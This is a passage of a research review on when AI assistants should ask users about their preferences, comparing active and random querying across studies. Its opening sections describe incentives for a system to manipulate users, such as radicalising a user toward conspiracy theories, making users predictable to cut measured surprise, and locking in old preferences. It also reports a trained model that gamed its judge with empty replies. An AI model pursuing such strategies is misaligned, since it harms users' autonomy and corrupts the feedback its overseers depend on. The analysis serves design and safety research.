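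A system can pass this test and still manipulate its reward. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black according to a coin toss and is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. Either way, there is an even chance that the reward will favour a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will choose to be rewarded for losing, because losing is easier. They therefore define a stricter condition, uninfluenceable, under which the learned reward depends only on facts about the world that the system can't alter.

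*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers systems that change what people want. In one example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100, but it changes his tastes and each later one scores 100. If the system maximises Bob's total satisfaction over three or more steps, judging each step by his tastes at the time, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

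Carroll and colleagues don't discuss divergence signals, but their argument extends to a system that earns reward by keeping surprise low. The expected Shannon surprise of a user's choice has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{Shannon}}]=H(\text{user})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{user}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

Learning can reduce only the second part, the gap between the user's actual choice probabilities and the model's. If the user picks detailed and short replies equally often, expected surprise stays at 0.69 nats even with a perfect model. If the assistant steers the user into picking detailed replies 95% of the time, expected surprise can fall to 0.20 nats. The assistant can therefore earn more reward by making the user more predictable than it could by learning alone.

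Penalising only the second part would remove this incentive, but the system could still gain by discouraging the user from changing, since every change creates a new gap. It could also avoid evidence by asking nothing or by showing only pairs whose answers it can predict. A penalty for each question can also give the system a reason to keep users predictable, if it plans far enough ahead, because predictable users trigger fewer questions.

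Asking more questions might not correct the problem. Carroll and colleagues show that a system trained on a person's initial preferences may act to keep those preferences from changing, which they call reward lock-in. Retraining on fresh labels may not help, because by then the person may sincerely report the preference that the system has preserved. Divergence would then be low, and the model would appear to have learned successfully.

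These incentives arise only if the system optimises its behaviour for low divergence. A fixed rule that asks whenever measured surprise exceeds a threshold is not rewarded for low surprise. Planning over shorter periods can remove some incentives to influence people, but Carroll and colleagues note that clickbait is rewarded immediately. They compared eight objectives for systems whose users can change, and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best action may be to do nothing. A designer can at least keep divergence out of the reward and evaluate the system on comparisons whose selection and wording it does not control.

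## Does active querying beat random questions when preferences are stable?

A rule for choosing questions is worth using only if the answers it collects improve the model more than answers to random questions would. Researchers have mostly tested this with labellers whose preferences stay the same, which makes the test simple because old labels never go out of date. They give two copies of a system the same number of labels, let one choose its questions while the other draws them at random, and compare how much each learns. In nearly all of these studies, the system asks a question every round until its budget runs out, so they test how it chooses questions but not how it decides whether to ask.

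### Early tests in simulated control

Christiano and colleagues made this comparison in 2017, when they switched off parts of their system one at a time. The full system chose pairs of clips by ensemble disagreement, and one reduced version chose them at random. The labels came from each task's true score instead of from people, with 700 labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Choosing by disagreement had mixed results and made the agent worse in some tasks. Christiano and colleagues had called disagreement a crude approximation. They would have preferred to choose questions by expected value of information, but left that to later work.

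Poddar and colleagues had more success with VPL in 2024. Their simulated users wanted different things from the same simulated robot or agent, and the system chose each new user's questions by information gain. It used half as many labels as a system that asked random questions and performed just as well.

The two studies used questions for different purposes. The 2017 reward models had to learn a whole task from scratch, so their early disagreements may have reflected little more than their random initialization. VPL's encoder had already learned how users vary and only had to identify the type of user.

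### Choosing labels to train a language model

Random questions can miss a feature that affects which reply a user prefers. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) constructed a case with $N$ prompts and two possible replies to each. For all but one prompt, the replies differ in a single feature, so labels for those prompts give no information about other features. For the remaining prompt, the better reply also depends on a second feature. A system that draws $T$ prompts at random, with $T$ much smaller than $N$, will probably never draw that prompt. It then fits its labels by putting all the weight on the first feature, and so chooses the wrong reply to the prompt it missed. This failure has a probability of at least $1-2T/N$, or 98% with 100 labels and 10,000 prompts. Their method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), asks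 about the prompt and pair of replies whose reward difference is most uncertain. They prove that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Both results concern the worst prompt. In the example, the system with random questions still picks the right reply to the other 9,999 prompts, so its average error is close to zero. The failure is serious if the rare prompt is about mixing two medicines, but most users would never notice it.

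APO also beat random selection in experiments. Using GPT-2, a small early language model, and a collection of film reviews, Das and colleagues found a significant improvement in both the reward model and the language model trained on it. They report a similar improvement in the trained language model using Gemma 2B, a newer model with about 2 billion parameters, and Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of human choices between more and less helpful or harmless replies.

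Ji and colleagues, whose uncertainty threshold came up earlier, report that their system matched ordinary DPO with about half as many labels. The labels came from GPT-4's ratings of replies in a public dataset. Some of the reduction may come from the system also training on its own predicted answers to the questions it skipped, rather than from its choice of questions.

An active method can also behave much like a random one. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove this for APO in a simple case. Suppose a model has to learn ten unrelated preferences, nine strong ones with a reward gap of 1 between the two options and a weak one with a gap of 0.1. The number of labels needed to establish which option wins grows roughly with one over the square of the gap, so the weak preference needs about 100 times as many as a strong one. APO chooses questions by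 how uncertain each estimate is, even when the winner is already clear, so it spreads its labels almost evenly over all ten preferences. If each strong preference needs one unit of labels, APO needs about 1,000 units to settle all ten. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the predicted gap from the uncertainty, so it stops asking about a preference once the winner is clear and needs about 109 units.

That saving is less useful than it looks. After the first ten units, even an evenly spread set of labels would have settled the nine strong preferences, and almost all the remaining labels go to the user's one very weak preference. Zhao and Jun aim to predict the winner of every pair, so near-ties are the hardest part of their problem, but an assistant that gets a near-tie wrong does its user almost no harm.

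Zhao and Jun ran their main experiment on the human labels in Anthropic's HH dataset. A frozen language model with 2 billion parameters turned each reply into a list of features, and only the final layer, which weighs those features, learned from the labels. They requested labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. With their rule, the model predicted unseen choices more accurately than with random selection or any of four other active methods, including APO.

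The ranking of two active methods can depend on where the experiment stops. D-optimal design, which chooses questions only to cover the feature space well, did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which queries the pairs with the smallest predicted gap, started slowly and almost caught up with the new rule by the end.

Zhao and Jun also checked whether the better reward models picked better replies. Each reward model chose one of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. The new rule scored better with both larger models than all five alternatives at three label budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

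In a further test on artificial data, uncertainty sampling, an active method, did worse than random selection. The pool contained 60 pairs with a clear winner and 40 near-ties that all depended on much the same feature. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on the near-ties and gathered little information about anything else. After 10,000 and 20,000 labels, it had confidently identified the winner in far fewer pairs than any other method. The new rule did best on this measure, but it was designed to optimise something very close to it.

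### A few questions for one user

Training a general chat assistant can take thousands of labels, but a single user might answer 15 questions. Reducing the number of questions matters more for a single user, and several systems try to do this by learning in advance how people's preferences vary.

PReF, which describes each user by a few weights on shared base scores, had the largest reported reduction in questions. Shenfeld and colleagues compared questions chosen for their uncertainty with random ones, using GPT-4o to play the users. PReF predicted a new user's choices as well with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones, or about 2.7 times as many.

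They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of replies. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used the answers to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the last 15, one reply was GPT-4o's standard answer and the other was a version rewritten to suit the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the rewritten reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). Some chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

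This result is good evidence that 15 answers can be enough to personalise replies. It doesn't show that the choice of questions mattered, because no volunteer answered 15 random questions instead. The volunteers also never saw replies rewritten for other users, so part of their preference may have been for rewritten replies in general.

A study of this size would probably have missed the effect of choosing questions anyway. With simulated users, PReF's replies beat the standard ones 77% of the time after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. If choosing questions reduces the number needed by a factor of 2.7, 15 random answers are as useful as about 6 chosen ones, and choosing the questions would raise the win rate by about 6 points. The confidence interval in the human study is plus or minus 10 points. Each group would need about 150 people for a 6-point difference between two groups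 to just reach statistical significance.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller saving. Its system, Pep, asks a new user five questions before it helps with a medical, mathematical, commonsense or social problem. For each problem, Pep could ask about 20 to 30 preferences, such as how formal or detailed the explanation should be, but a typical user cares about only two to four. Pep first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. In one example, if the user rejects a conversational tone, Pep next asks about formal definitions, but if the user likes it, Pep asks about humour.

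The users were simulated, and the baseline was a version of Pep that asked random questions but drew the same inferences from the answers. Bose and colleagues scored both versions on a scale where 0% matches assuming average preferences and 100% matches knowing the user's preferences exactly. After five questions, the random version scored 21% and the version that chose its questions scored 24%. Pep did about as well with five chosen questions as with six random ones.

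Five questions picked at random from 25 should cover, on average, only 0.6 of the three things a user cares about. They still delivered seven eighths of the improvement, because Pep could infer a lot from answers about related preferences. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned correlations between preferences, the system improved very slowly however many questions it asked. Pep's choice of questions did depend on users' answers, even though it beat random questions only narrowly. When two users answered the same question differently, Pep's next question differed in 39% to 62% of cases.

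Pep's main comparison is with an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. On a scale where 0 means a generic reply and 100 means full knowledge of the user, Pep averaged 80.8 and the trained model 68.5. A system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences scored 75.5, higher than the trained model. Asking questions can therefore give worse results than asking none if the questions are bad or the answers are used badly.

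### When a better model leaves less to gain

Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF experiments tested the same way of choosing questions with five different models. Each model learned to judge movements in 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, navigating a maze or twirling a pen with a robot hand. It started with eight labels and then asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The labels were simulated, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong. Zhou and Biyik ran every model 12 times with questions chosen by information gain and 12 times with random ones. They scored each model by the log probability it gave to unseen answers, averaged over the whole run.

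| Model | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted around one trained network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling of the network's last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (one network with random parts switched off) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions improved the ensemble's score a lot, but PreferenceEKF's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. With chosen questions, PreferenceEKF still scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Subtracting PreferenceEKF's gain from that lead implies that PreferenceEKF with random questions beat the ensemble with chosen questions by about 0.04, so switching from the ensemble to PreferenceEKF improved the score more than choosing the questions did.

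PreferenceEKF was often well ahead of the other models after the first eight labels, so the remaining questions could improve it less. Similarly, Pep's good inferences from a few answers compensated for choosing questions at random.

The gains in predicting labels also didn't lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train controllers for the simulated tasks, all the methods produced controllers of similar quality.

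The advantage disappeared when Zhou and Biyik repeated the experiment with crowdsourced human judgements of the same kinds of movement. None of the five models did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and all of them predicted the answers poorly. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators wanted different things, which a model of one person can't represent.

### A loss in online training

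The strongest evidence against actively choosing questions comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They tested active selection in online DPO, where a language model writes several replies to each prompt, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the model trains on those labels before writing the next batch. All the judges were other models, ranging from an older, fairly weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5. Each run used about 10,000 prompts, and the trained models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

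The active method first selected the prompts to which the model's replies were most varied and unpredictable, then chose the pairs of replies with the largest predicted difference in reward. The baseline chose pairs at random, with the same number of labels. Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of the same model before this training.

They summarize the difference from active selection as negligible, but random selection did better in most of their detailed results. It had the higher win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge, each averaged over three runs. In all six combinations judged by GPT-5 or one of its two smaller versions, random selection was ahead, by 3 to 19 points. On general instructions judged by GPT-5 itself, random selection reached a win rate of 54.7% and active selection reached 49.0%, about what the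 model would have scored without further training.

A model can have a high win rate and still be broken, so Oh and colleagues also tested general abilities on seven standard benchmarks. In one run, the model gradually learned to write nothing, and it returned an empty reply to every test prompt. These harmless but unhelpful replies still won more than 70% of the time, as judged by a reward model trained to recognise safe replies.

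Active selection sometimes prevented such collapses. When Gemma 2B was trained to be harmless, its average benchmark score fell by 10 or 12 points with random selection, depending on the judge, but hardly changed with active selection. Oh and colleagues consider this the clearest benefit of active selection and suggest that it makes training more stable in weaker models.

Their full results make even that benefit uncertain. Average scores fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. One of those three involved a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which collapsed only with active selection. In most of these cases, scores varied so much between the three runs that probably one run collapsed and the other two were normal. That would mean about six collapses in 81 runs with random selection and three in 81 with active selection,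 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Active selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. Most of the smaller systems avoid this problem. Choosing questions lengthened a PreferenceEKF run only from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes, and Pep has about 10,000 parameters in total. The extra computing matters less when the labels come from people, whose time is expensive, than when a model can supply as many as the researchers want.

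Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method on two datasets, and no model larger than 7 billion parameters. With larger models, careful selection might help even less, or training might have different effects. The experiment also provides little evidence about a single user, since each judge applied one fixed standard to every prompt and never lost patience.

### Why the results differ

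These studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Source of labels | Labels per run | Chosen questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated, one standard per task | 700 to 5,500 | Mixed |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Simulated users, one at a time | 15 chosen, over 40 random | Same accuracy with 2.7 times fewer labels |
| Bose and colleagues | Simulated users, one at a time | 5 | About one question saved in six |
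| Zhou and Biyik | Simulated, one standard per task | 60 | From a clear gain to none, depending on the model |
| Zhou and Biyik | Many human annotators | 60 | No gain |
| Zhao and Jun | Many human annotators | Batches of 50 | More accurate |
| Oh and colleagues | Other models | About 10,000 | Usually worse |

The rule for choosing questions is the best-tested explanation. Zhou and Biyik changed only this rule, replacing information gain first with disagreement between sampled models and then with the unpredictability of the answer. Information gain was the only rule with which all five models did at least about as well as with random questions. Zhao and Jun also found clear differences between five active methods when they compared them on the same human labels.

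The selection rule may well explain the poor results in online DPO. Oh and colleagues selected pairs with a large predicted difference in reward, whereas Ji and colleagues and Zhao and Jun favour pairs with a small one. A label corrects the model by one minus the probability the model gave to that answer. For an accurate model, the average correction is therefore 0.5 on a pair it predicts at 50-50 and only 0.095 on a pair it predicts with 95% confidence. Pairs with large differences have less noisy labels and produce a large correction when the model is confidently wrong, but most of the answers will confirm what the model already predicts. None of these studies tested information gain under the same conditions as Oh and colleagues, so this explanation is a conjecture.

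Two of the studies give direct evidence that the model's prior knowledge also matters. Pep did much worse when the correlations between preferences were removed, and in Zhou and Biyik's experiments a better model with random questions beat a worse one with chosen questions. Oh and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. They argue that these models learn so much in pretraining that they need only a little steering, which almost any labels will provide. They didn't test this by comparing models with more and less pretraining, but they did test whether better labels would help, using three versions of GPT-5 as judges. Random selection won with all three.

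They also suggest that the pool of replies was already informative. To see how much this could matter, suppose a share $s$ of the pairs in a pool are equally informative about the user and the rest reveal nothing. A perfect selection rule then needs $s$ times as many questions as random selection to learn as much. If 80% of the pairs are informative, it needs 8 questions where random selection needs 10, and even a small flaw in the rule could cancel the saving. If 10% are informative, it needs one question instead of ten. The rare prompt in Das and colleagues' proof is the extreme case, with one useful prompt in $N$. An experimenter could test this explanation by adding near-identical pairs to the pool and measuring whether the advantage of active selection grows, but none of these studies did so.

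Any advantage from active querying must shrink as the label budget approaches the size of a fixed pool, because the order of the questions no longer matters once the system has labeled the whole pool. Zhao and Jun's results show that the ranking of methods can change well before then. The budget doesn't explain everything, though, because Pep gained little with only five questions.

It is unclear whether disagreement between people makes active querying fail. Choosing questions helped in some studies of a single simulated user and failed with Zhou and Biyik's crowd of annotators, which suggests that disagreement was the problem. But their experiment switched from simulated to human labels at the same time as it switched from one labeller to many, so careless answers could also explain the failure. Disagreement also doesn't always prevent active querying from working, because Zhao and Jun's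 method succeeded on human labels that came from many people. A clean test would ask each person enough questions to fit a separate model, choosing the questions actively for half of the people and at random for the rest.

The least tested explanation is calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model may need good calibration to choose good questions. Zhou and Biyik measured calibration on one of their tasks, and PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five models, yet it gained almost nothing from choosing its questions. A model can accurately estimate how often its predictions fail without being able to identify which question would improve them. To isolate the effect of calibration, researchers would have to distort one model's uncertainty without changing its predictions, then see whether its questions got worse.

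## Does asking help a system keep up with a user who changes?

If users' preferences can change, the case for asking new questions depends on how often they change and how many of those changes the system would detect from ordinary use.

### How often preferences change

*HorizonBench* surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences about things such as food, crowds, planning and risk. They also named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and picked six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether they had done it and rated those six again.

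The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. That happened after 17.5% of the 470 events with complete data (95% confidence interval: 13.2% to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved changed by an average of 3.64 points. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising to 45.7% with a two-point cut-off and falling to 6.6% with a four-point one.

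When an event changed preferences, it changed 2.61 of the six on average. So a given preference on a participant's list changed this way in about 7.6% of two-week periods, or roughly 4% a week, which is close to the 5% assumed in the earlier examples. But participants had picked these preferences because the event might affect them, so most of their other preferences probably changed less often.

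Some of the jumps must also be noise. If every rating had a 13% chance of moving three points for reasons unrelated to the event, about 18% of events would meet the definition. Plans that participants cancelled would give a background rate for comparison, but the researchers left them out of this estimate. The sample was unusual too, since 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

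*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied behavior rather than self-reports, following 1,554 interests through 30 days of social-media activity. In 77% of cases the user kept returning to the topic. Interest faded in 13%, grew into a new focus in 8%, and spiked briefly in 1%. If a system had asked about each interest at the end of the month, most answers would have confirmed what it already had on record.

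These figures describe attention to topics, which can change without any change in taste. They also come from synthetic users rather than individual people. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools about ten real users with similar interests and draws the synthetic users from that pool, which could hide one person's sudden change among the others' steady histories. The analysis also probably undercounts brief interests, because it covers only sustained ones.

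### Twenty-five models and an outdated preference

*HorizonBench* uses its survey to build a test for chat assistants. The test contains six months of generated conversation, about 4,300 turns, for each of 360 simulated users, with a record of every preference behind it. From time to time a life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but doesn't announce the new preferences.

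In one history, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia goes through a breakup and finds stories and imagery comforting. Over the next two months, her restaurant burns, the community rebuilds it, she wins a heritage award, and she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant to boost her confidence. The model under test has to choose the best of five replies, one of which tells her a story.

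The researchers selected the 4,245 questions to be hard. They had five models try each candidate question without seeing the history, and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. A model can therefore score below the 20% expected from guessing, and the scores are weak evidence of how often an assistant would misjudge its user in daily life. A looser filter raised average accuracy by 11.9 points.

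| Developer | Models and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (52.8%), 3.7 Sonnet (47.8%), Opus 4 (45.1%), Sonnet 4.5 (34.0%), 3.5 Haiku (32.5%), Sonnet 4 (32.2%), 3.5 Sonnet (29.8%), Haiku 4.5 (23.0%) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.2%), 3 Pro (40.9%), 3 Flash (25.8%), 2.0 Flash (24.7%), 2.5 Pro (22.8%), 2.0 Flash-Lite (20.9%), 2.5 Flash-Lite (19.5%), 2.5 Flash (15.7%), 3.1 Flash-Lite (15.1%) |
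| OpenAI | GPT-4o (24.6%), GPT-4.1 (19.5%), o3 (16.5%), o1 (16.0%), o4-mini (15.3%), o3-mini (14.9%), GPT-5 (13.5%), GPT-5-mini (12.5%) |

Two newer models answered a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.3% on the full set of these questions, so Gemini 4 Argon is probably ahead of all 25 models in the table.

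All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, averaging 25.1% accuracy compared with 27.9% when it had not. When they chose a wrong reply, it matched the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models were above 25%, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin.

The tendency to err toward the outdated preference is less general than this suggests. Three language models wrote the histories, and the share of errors that matched the outdated preference was 38.2% for histories by o3, 25.7% for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all of the excess therefore comes from o3's histories, which supply less than a quarter of the questions. The drop in accuracy on changed preferences is more consistent but small, at 2.5 to 2.9 points across all three sets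 of histories. Most errors had a more basic cause, since the tested models often failed to identify preferences that had never changed.

Forgetting doesn't explain the drop either. The researchers generated shorter histories in which the user had expressed the preference at most 14 days before the question. Accuracy on unchanged preferences rose slightly, but the accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences grew to 5.7 points.

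The histories usually contained enough evidence to work out the change. In about two thirds of them, the user expressed the new preference more often than the old one, so a program that recognised and counted these mentions would have favoured the right one. The models didn't consistently do better in those histories. In histories written by o3, the models averaged 20.8% when the new preference was more frequent and 34.4% when the old one was.

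People could often infer a change from the life event. For 60 questions, the researchers showed three annotators the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then asked which of five values now described the user. The majority chose the intended value on 86.7% of the questions. This is encouraging for methods that look for traces of change, but the annotators had a much easier job than an assistant because they knew which preference to consider and which conversation to read.

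Searching the history for relevant passages made the models worse. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 9.9 points when it was given only the ten turns that a keyword search ranked highest. A conversation about a fire or a promotion shares few words with a later question about tone, so the search found the crucial conversation for only 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of turns at random would have found it for 22.1%.

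### One sentence that states the change

For the 200 questions given to the newer models, the researchers cut each history down to the relevant conversations: those expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the life event, and any expressing the new preference. With these shorter histories, GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full histories.

Accuracy rose when the user also said, in one sentence added to the conversation about the life event, that a preference had changed and what it was now. The gain was 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95% confidence interval: 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19). A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words.

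A user's answer to a well-aimed question would add much the same sentence to the history. The gain was also largest when the system had the least evidence of a change. When the life event was the only sign, the sentence added 26.6 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11.9 for Gemini 4 Argon. When the user had also expressed the new preference later, it added 16.4 and 9.9.

Taking notes did not work as a substitute. The researchers had both models read the shortened history, take notes, and answer from those notes. The models were told to record any preference that had changed, but their scores fell to 21.5% and 42.0%.

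The added sentence described a change, which may matter. In a separate test with the 25 older models, the researchers rewrote o3's conversations so that users clearly expressed all their preferences, both old and new. Average accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 27.9%. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different models and questions, but it suggests that an assistant should record an answer as a dated change, such as "used to want detail, now wants brevity", rather than just add "wants brevity" to a list that already contains the opposite.

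None of this tests a policy of asking. The researchers knew which preference had changed and when, and they inserted a true statement in every case. An assistant would have to decide for itself when to ask and which preference to ask about, and it would also question users whose preferences hadn't changed.

In the simulation, a life event changes the user's preferences 15% of the time. As a rough calculation, suppose an assistant asks one question after every event, always about the preference that changed if one did, and that a question is half as bad as a wrong reply. For GPT-6 Astra, the answer then prevents $0.15 \times 0.22 = 0.033$ wrong replies each time the preference matters, so asking is worthwhile only if the preference will matter at least 16 times. For Gemini 4 Argon, which infers more by itself, the preference must matter at least 31 times.

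How well the model uses the answer also limits the benefit of asking. Even after the user had stated the change, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time. An assistant built on it might improve as much by using answers better as by timing its questions better.

### How far passive learning can go

*HorizonBench* is a severe test of passive learning because its models have only conversations to learn from. HyperTrace, which keeps five weighted guesses about the user in plain language, learns from the user's choices between replies. Shen and colleagues tested it on 50 people from PRISM and 50 simulated people from another dataset, PersonaMem-v2, and measured how often it predicted the reply the user would choose. The table compares it with Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a summary of up to ten bullet points and revises it after every choice. The figures are averages after the first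 20 exchanges.

| Test | HyperTrace | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 61.4% | 54.4% |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 37.7% | 30.4% |
| PRISM, with 80% of choices withheld | 55.7% | 45.8% |
| PRISM, the 20 people with the most conversations | 53.0% | 42.2% |

HyperTrace's accuracy rose above its first-exchange level by 22 points on PRISM and 16 points on PersonaMem-v2, though the system never chose to ask the user a question.

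The third row matters most for deciding when to ask. With every choice available, a cheaper configuration of HyperTrace scored 58.8%, so removing four fifths of the labels lowered its score by only about three points. If most labels are nearly redundant, a system has little reason to request them often. However, the experiment doesn't show whether a carefully chosen fifth of the labels would have done better than the fifth that remained. PRISM already contains the withheld choices, so that comparison would need no new data.

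HyperTrace's performance also stayed fairly steady when users started new conversations. Between the 18th and 22nd exchanges, when 41 of the 50 PRISM users did so, Dynamic Cheatsheet's performance fell sharply. But users can start a new conversation without changing their preferences, and PRISM doesn't record whose preferences changed.

HyperTrace is passive only in the sense that it doesn't ask questions. It learns from explicit comparisons that participants made as part of a study, and few assistants receive so many. Ordinary behaviour is much harder to interpret. HyperTrace's own accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.4% to 50.5% when it learned from every exchange, without the filter that skips uninformative ones.

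Behaviour is weaker evidence of a user's preferences than explicit feedback. In the data Jiang and colleagues used to build user profiles, about 64% of the events were skips, where the user scrolled past something, perhaps from dislike or hurry. To accept a long-term interest, the researchers required about 20 explicit actions that supported it, such as likes or saves, or about 100 implicit ones, such as watching a video for a long time. They chose these thresholds by trial and error for one dataset, so the five-to-one ratio may not hold elsewhere, but it shows why a system that rarely gets explicit feedback may be slow to notice a change.

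A passive system must also stop relying on interests that have expired, such as planning a cruise that the user has since taken. Jiang and colleagues tested this by asking models for help after a short-term interest had expired. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 25.7% of cases when it wrote and revised its own memory, and in 51.4% when it used a commercial memory product that stores separate facts and retrieves those closest to the request. Agents that searched the user's files did so in 37% to 40% of cases. For interests like these, storing a likely end date might work as well as asking.

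Users can also correct the assistant without waiting for a question. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users with three preferences each, such as wanting the key points at the end of a reply. Each user worked with an assistant on 20 problems, one per session, and objected whenever a reply violated a preference. After each session, the assistant reviewed the conversation and updated its notes. The notes generally led to more solved problems and fewer objections, with the fastest improvement in the first few sessions.

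The quality of the notes mattered. One small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, solved slightly fewer problems with notes than without, until the researchers trained it to record users' objections more completely. A three-session study with 19 people also found that memory improved the collaboration, though participants saw problems when the assistant applied a preference from one kind of task to another.

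Mehri and colleagues present memory partly as a way to avoid repeated questions, which they expect users to find tedious. When a user changes, an objection is as informative as the added sentence in *HorizonBench*, and it usually comes right after the reply that caused it. If people always objected, an assistant would hardly need to ask, but the user with the new job closed the reply after three seconds without objecting. Mehri and colleagues designed their simulated users to object, and those users' preferences never changed.

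### Chosen and random questions for drivers with changing moods

Basu and colleagues compared chosen questions with random ones for users whose preferences change. Their simulated drivers switched between two moods, as in the model described earlier. One version of the system used volume removal to pick chains of questions from a set of 10,000, while the other drew chains at random from the same set. Both asked the same number, up to 600, and the researchers measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights.

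Averaged over five simulated drivers, choosing the questions instead of asking random ones sped up learning for one of the two moods. It made no comparable difference to the other mood or to the rule for moving between them. The drivers in this comparison always gave the answer they were most likely to give. In a separate test with noisy drivers, the system still learned the weights, but that test did not compare chosen questions with random ones. Volume removal can favour questions that the user would answer almost at random, so the benefit for real, inconsistent people might be smaller.

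In another simulation, the system learned the weights for a driver's mood faster when the driver spent more time in that mood, because more of the answers reflected it. A user who has just changed has given many answers from the old state and few from the new one, so a system may be slow to learn the new preference.

Basu and colleagues also ran a study with ten people. They learned two sets of weights for each person, then asked how much the person would like to ride in a car that drove according to each set. People rated these cars above cars with altered weights, so the system had learned something true about their preferences. But the two sets were nearly the same, with average rewards that differed by 6% to 12%, and people's ratings didn't depend significantly on the mood that the opening clip was meant to create. The researchers suggest that safe, legal driving leaves little room for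 differences between moods, and that their simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. Because the study produced so little change in people's preferences, it can't show whether the method follows changes in real people.

Both versions asked a question in every round, so the result is about which questions to ask, not when to ask them. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* has the same limitation.

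### Deciding when to interrupt a computer user

Kapoor and Horvitz's work on BusyBody comes closer to testing when to ask. The program has to decide at each moment whether to ask if the user is busy, and it can't go back to a moment that has passed. Researchers call this stream-based active learning, as opposed to choosing from a fixed pool of questions. In 2008, Kapoor and Horvitz observed that existing methods added labels, but none removed outdated labels or brought back old ones that had become relevant again.

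Their first rule, from 2007, accounted for only some kinds of change. To estimate the value of a new label, the program used a moving buffer of the user's recent activity, so if the user began spending afternoons in spreadsheets, labels about spreadsheets gained value. But the formula assumed that the same activity always meant the same thing, which stops being true when a preference changes. If spreadsheets used to mean idle browsing and now mean urgent work, the buffer looks the same as before, and the program has no new reason to ask.

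Kapoor and Horvitz found in simulations that this rule beat uncertainty-based asking, but those simulations couldn't reveal the problem. They used two weeks of data from one manager and one developer, and held out a random fifth of the labelled moments for testing, so a test moment from Wednesday could sit between training moments from Tuesday and Thursday. That checks whether the rule collects useful labels, but not whether it detects when earlier labels have stopped being true. Checking that would have required training on the first week and testing on the second.

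Kapoor and Horvitz (2007) address outdated labels in *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning*. When their method estimates that the model would be worth more without a given label, it sets the label aside and may restore it later. This suits someone who works on the same laptop at home, in the office and in meetings when the program has no record of where they are. It would also suit our user, whose old labels become useful again if the new job ends, because neither discounting nor Monitored Dueling Bandits would restore them.

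The 2008 field study put four versions of BusyBody on colleagues' computers for two weeks:

| Version | When it asked |
|---|---|
| Random | At random times, four times an hour unless the user changed the rate |
| Uncertainty | When the estimated chance that the user was busy lay between 25% and 75% |
| Value-based | When the expected benefit of the label exceeded the cost of interrupting |
| Value-based with forgetting | By the same rule, but with the option of setting labels aside and restoring them |

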